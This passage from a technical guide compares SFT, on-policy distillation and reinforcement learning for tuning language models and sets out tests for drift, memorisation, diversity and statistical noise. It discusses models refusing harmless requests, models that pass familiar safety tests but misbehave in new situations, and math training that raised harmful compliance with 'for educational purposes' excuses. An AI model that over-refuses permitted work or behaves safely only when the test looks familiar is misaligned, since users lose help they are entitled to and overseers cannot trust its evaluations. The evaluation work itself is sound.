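| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 23.9% | 96.4% | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SFT | 3.7% | 80.0% | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | PolicyAlign | 3.0% | 90.4% | 52.1 |

The two methods made the models almost equally safe, but SFT harmed their other performance much more. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 53.4% to 40.4% after SFT and rose slightly, to 54.2%, after PolicyAlign. The harmless requests in the test sounded dangerous, so they are a good check for excessive refusal.

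GRPO with a reward based on the same policy also trained on the student's own responses, and it kept the 7B model's general ability at 43.6, so sampling from the student probably explains much of the preserved ability. But the model fully answered only 82.0% of the harmless requests, about the same as after SFT, so the teacher's token-by-token guidance may be what limited excessive refusal. Wu and colleagues didn't try SFT on responses the student wrote when shown the policy, which would take less compute than either method. A lower learning rate might also have reduced the damage from SFT, as it did in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

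The choice of requests mattered as much as the training method. In one jailbreak test, 25.9% of attacks succeeded against the 7B PolicyAlign model trained on randomly chosen requests, compared with 12.4% with the selected requests and 13.7% for the SFT model. Sampling from the student therefore didn't guarantee better safety than SFT when the requests were chosen at random.

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, used only 100 harmful requests and no written policy. They made the teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to the model's internal activations, which caused it to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. To avoid copying this behaviour everywhere, they trained on harmful requests only and limited the loss to 50 tokens that the steering made much more likely:

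$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in S} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $S$ is the set of safety tokens, and $p$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Because the sum leaves out most of the vocabulary, it is lowest, unlike a full KL divergence, when the student gives each safety token $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability. The student therefore learns a weaker version of the teacher's tendency to refuse.

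In Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and the average score on general tests rose from 68.9 to 69.2. The gains were smaller in the Llama models. Llama-3-8B's attack success rate fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%, and it lost about half a point on the general tests. These starting rates are low because the tests were mostly direct harmful requests, whereas Wu and colleagues included harder jailbreaks. The main results include no separate test of excessive refusal, and a developer should add one before relying on a teacher that refuses everything.

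## Testing the tuned model for drift and memorisation

A model can score well on its trained task by learning the task or by memorising the form of the training prompts, and the score doesn't show what else has changed. A developer therefore needs tests that differ from the training data in known ways. These tests are needed even when the student trains on its own responses. *Denser neq Better* reports that on-policy self-distillation failed to prevent forgetting and could collapse on unfamiliar tasks.

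### Six tests in order

Each test needs a matching run on the untuned student, with the same prompts, sampling temperature and length limit. It makes sense to test the trained task first, because a model that hasn't learned it will need retraining anyway.

1. Test the trained task on new problems, including a variant that the training data left out.
2. Test abilities that the training didn't cover, and calculate the gain and drop as Chen and colleagues did. Include tasks with written answers as well as multiple choice.
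3. Test instruction following with reworded and reformatted prompts. Rename the options, move the instruction to the end, or ask for a table instead of a paragraph.
4. Draw ten or more responses to each of a few hundred open-ended prompts, and measure how much they differ.
5. Compare response length, the share of responses that hit the length limit, and the frequency of stock phrases. A shift in perplexity is too ambiguous to replace these counts.
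6. Test safety in situations unlike the training data. Use plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and tasks that tempt the model to misbehave. Repeat some of them in the format of the training prompts.

In *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, the blogger nrehiew describes a small experiment that shows why the first test needs to measure more than the pass rate. Each model had to fix a bug in a function and change nothing else. The models were trained on some kinds of bug and tested on others. Running the code alone would have shown little difference between them, since the SFT model fixed 77.5% of the functions and the reinforcement learning model 79.2%. But the SFT model rewrote much more code, scoring 0.450 on a measure of rewriting, compared with 0.063 for the reinforcement learning model.

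A model's safety can change even when its training data has nothing to do with safety. Ren and colleagues trained three base models only on maths, using responses with long reasoning, and all three then complied with more harmful requests. The increase was much smaller when they removed the reasoning but kept the same problems and final solutions. After training with the reasoning, 67.3% of responses to harmful requests contained excuses such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. Safety tests should also look different from any safety training, because Kutasov and colleagues found that a model could do well on a familiar test and still misbehave elsewhere.

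All six tests should score text that the model writes itself. Some benchmarks score prepared answers instead, and Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, bounds the error this can cause. Let $\ell$ rate the harm in a response from 0 to 1, let $P$ be the distribution of the model's own responses and let $Q$ be that of the prepared ones. Then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\bigr| \le \text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

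Razeghi's version has an extra factor of 2, which is unnecessary for a score between 0 and 1. In the earlier three-token example, the student and teacher differ by 0.65 on this measure, so a score measured on the teacher's openings could differ from the score on the student's by up to 65 percentage points. Two models rarely write the same long response, so for whole responses the measure is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any error.

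### A test that changes the rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues designed a test of memorisation that other developers can copy. They trained a model under one rule, stated a different rule in the prompt, and checked whether the model followed the new rule.

They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In GeneralPoints, the model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions in training and with "left" or "right" in the test. After some initial SFT, Chu and colleagues continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal compute. The table gives results under the new rules, as the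 share of card games solved or of navigation steps chosen correctly:

| Task | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT left the model worse than its starting checkpoint every time. SFT also made it worse when the rules stayed fixed and the images changed. The checkpoint scored 23.6% on red cards. Training it on black cards lowered that score to 13.7% with SFT and raised it to 41.2% with reinforcement learning.

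Reinforcement learning improved the card results by only 3 or 4 points, a smaller effect than the title suggests. The reinforcement learning runs also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. With one round of checking, the gain on new card rules was 0.48 points, and with ten rounds it was 5.99. Reinforcement learning could not replace SFT, because without initial SFT the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards.

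### Why SFT failed the test

Later studies attribute such failures to the data and the training schedule. Lin and colleagues found that their Sokoban model solved no puzzles after they renamed the moves. To check whether it had lost the skill or was ignoring the prompt, they built a version in which the prompt gave new names for the moves but the program accepted only the old ones. A Qwen model trained on bare answers solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play the game but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

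Varying the prompts fixed this in Sokoban, but it didn't fix the card rule that Chu and colleagues had used:

| Training of the Qwen model | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 23% | 6% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 71% | 7% |
| Worked reasoning, one rule | 90% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 80% | 80% |

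Values of 11 to 13 never appeared in training, so that test changes the arithmetic as well as the rule. Worked reasoning helped with the arithmetic, and varied prompts helped with the rule. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites several other studies in which models trained without written reasoning generalised poorly.

Lin and colleagues' result supports SFT less strongly than it appears to. The worked reasoning in the SFT data came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the data drew on what that model had learned through reinforcement learning. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average test score, which inflates the reported scores for every method.

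Ren and colleagues suggest that short training can explain poor transfer to other subjects. One pass over long maths solutions improved Qwen3-14B-Base at maths but did little for other subjects. After eight passes, its coding score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its graduate-level science score from 44.1% to 63.3%. Eight passes over short human solutions of uneven quality to the same problems lowered the two scores to 20.4% and 38.4%. Longer training doesn't help every student model, since the 1.7B model in the same family gained little or nothing even from the long solutions.

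*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that read images, attributes part of RL's advantage to the difficulty of the training problems. Methods like GRPO learn nothing from a prompt when every sampled answer is right or every one is wrong, so they train mostly on problems of medium difficulty. An SFT dataset can be filtered in the same way.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues instead that the SFT objective itself is at fault. Its evidence is that SFT also failed in Chu and colleagues' tests when the training responses contained errors. But adding errors to the responses leaves the prompts as narrow as before, and the fake Sokoban test is more direct evidence that narrow prompts were the problem. The general claim in Chu and colleagues' title hasn't held up, but their test is still useful because it revealed a real fault in the models they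 trained.

### Comparing data sources fairly

A fair comparison of two sources changes who writes the responses and as little else as possible:

1. Collect responses to the same prompts from both sources and apply the same filter.
2. Keep only the prompts for which both sources have an accepted response.
3. Match the number of training tokens.
4. Tune the learning rate separately for each source, with the same number of trials, on prompts that the final test doesn't use.
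5. Choose the checkpoint by the same rule for both, and report the drop as well as the gain.

Matching the two datasets by token count is harder when their responses differ in length. Suppose the student's responses average 250 tokens and the teacher's 1,000. One response to each of 10,000 prompts gives 2.5 million tokens from the student and 10 million from the teacher. Cutting the teacher's set to 2,500 prompts would equalise the tokens but reduce the range of problems. Drawing four student responses per prompt equalises the tokens and keeps the same prompts in both sets, but gives the student's data more variety per prompt. A developer can also run the comparison with one response per prompt, and trust a result that appears in both comparisons.

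The second step also removes problems that only the teacher can solve, so a separate comparison should use every response from each source that passes the filter. The first comparison measures the effect of which model wrote the responses, and this one measures which dataset is more useful.

Using the same learning rate for both datasets can create an on-policy advantage. Unlikely tokens cause larger weight updates, so a rate that suits the student's samples may be too high for the teacher's. Joshi and colleagues eliminated a 33-point drop by changing only the learning rate and batch size. A rate that is too low can hide an on-policy advantage, because neither dataset then changes the model enough to cause forgetting.

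Faulty baselines have misled comparisons of training methods too. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) examined several methods that blend SFT with reinforcement learning and had reportedly beaten plain SFT. It found two software bugs in the SFT baselines. One discarded most of each batch's gradient when the software split the batch into parts and kept the optimiser in CPU memory. The other gave every part equal weight regardless of its token count. Fixing both raised SFT's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. One rival study had also used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large for its baseline, which lowered SFT's score by another 5.5 points when Limozin and colleagues reproduced it. With sound baselines, SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat every blended method on maths by at least 3.8 points.

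Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*, show how much the amount of data matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and averaged its scores on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning had used eight responses per prompt, while the usual SFT comparison uses one correct response. They therefore also ran SFT with the full number, about 138,000, including wrong answers:

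| Source of the SFT responses | One correct response per prompt | As many responses as reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The student after reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from the tuned student, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The untuned model scored 33.8, and reinforcement learning raised the score to 43.8. With one response per prompt, reinforcement learning looks at least 5 points better than SFT on any of these sources. When both use the same number of responses, SFT on the tuned student's responses matches reinforcement learning. Repeating a smaller set of responses for about the same compute did worse, so the gain came from having more distinct responses.

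The table also suggests a 7-point advantage for responses from a model close to the student, but part of this may come from the scoring. With one response per prompt, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's responses scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing should give about 10%. Lack of knowledge can't explain a score that far below chance. A more likely cause is that the scoring program couldn't find the model's answers. MMLU-Pro and a close variant account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points between that model and the one trained with reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues also used a single learning rate for all the SFT runs, so their ranking of sources doesn't meet the fourth condition above.

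### Diversity within one model and across models

To measure diversity, a developer can convert each response into a vector that represents its meaning and compare the vectors. For $K$ responses, diversity is one minus their average similarity:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

Measured diversity depends on which responses are compared. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured it in two ways. They compared several responses to one prompt to see whether the model kept giving the same answer, and one response to each of many prompts to see whether it used the same template for everything. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalised better than SFT but greatly reduced the variety of responses to a single prompt. Their models are old, but the two measures are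 still useful.

A third measure compares different models' responses to the same prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and studied more than 70 models. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models also gave very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Mixing responses from several teachers may therefore add less variety than the number of teachers suggests. A developer can measure the similarity between the teachers' responses before generating the full dataset, and between the student's responses and each teacher's before and after training.

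Similarity scores can miss differences in approach, since two proofs may share most of their words but use different methods. Hou and colleagues had a model label the methods in each maths solution and found 138, many of them rare. When they trained on solutions without the rare methods, the tuned model used those methods in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 after ordinary training. Such counts need a reliable labeller. They would also fall if the model gave fewer correct answers of any kind, so the developer should report them as a share of all correct answers.

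All these measures need the same sampling temperature before and after training. They also apply to on-policy methods, because nrehiew saw the model's entropy fall more sharply in on-policy distillation than in reinforcement learning.

### How much of a difference is noise

IFEval has 541 prompts. If a model follows the instructions in 80% of them, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{541}} \approx 0.017$$

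or about 1.7 percentage points. For the difference between two independent runs with similar scores, it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 2.4 points. A 95% interval extends almost 5 points either side, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance.

Pairing the results by prompt reduces this noise, because some prompts are hard for both models and others are easy for both. Only the prompts on which the models disagree affect the difference. Suppose the new model succeeds on 40 prompts where the old one fails, and fails on 20 where the old one succeeds. The difference is 20 prompts, or 3.7 points. With $b = 40$, $c = 20$ and $n = 541$, its standard error is

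$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.014$$

The gap is now 2.6 standard errors, compared with 1.5 if the developer ignores the pairing.

This calculation accounts for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. Another run on the same data in a different random order would give a slightly different model. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference rises from 1.4 points to about 2.6 with one run per source, or about 1.9 with three. The 3.7-point gap is then 1.4 standard errors with one run per source and 2.0 with three.

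How much results vary between training runs depends on the test. Over three SFT runs, Limozin and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.9 points on a small science test and 0.2 on the average of six maths tests. Hou and colleagues trained each model once, so their standard errors of about 0.4 points cover only the choice of test questions. Even without counting variation between runs, the 0.6-point lead of their best SFT model over reinforcement learning is only about one standard error.

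Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests and no real change, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The developer should decide before training which results would block a release, and use new prompts to repeat any test that gives a surprising result.

### From symptom to next check

Several faults can cause the same drop in a score, so the raw responses are worth reading before retraining. The table gives a likely cause for each common symptom and a quick way to check for it.

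| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The trained task fails when the prompt changes a rule or a name | The model memorised a fixed prompt | Score the same answers under the old rule; if they pass, vary the training prompts |
| A multiple-choice score is well below chance | The scoring program can't read the answers | Read 50 raw responses and correct the scoring |
| The trained task improves and other abilities fall | The learning rate is too high, or the data is too unlike the student's output | Retrain on the same data at a lower rate before changing the source |
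| Other abilities fall early in training on long reasoning, and responses get longer | Training is unfinished | Continue the run and see whether length and scores recover |
| Responses to one prompt become alike | The data has too little variety, or training made too many passes | Compare earlier checkpoints at the same temperature |
| A stock phrase appears in unrelated answers | The phrase is overused in the training data | Count it in the data and in the untuned student's responses |
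| The model refuses harmless requests | The safety data contains too many refusals | Test requests that only sound dangerous, and add helpful answers to similar ones |
| The model is safe in familiar tests but not in new situations | The safety data is too narrow | Test other situations, with and without the training system prompt |
| One source wins by a few points | Noise or unequal tuning | Pair the results by prompt, tune each source and repeat the runs |
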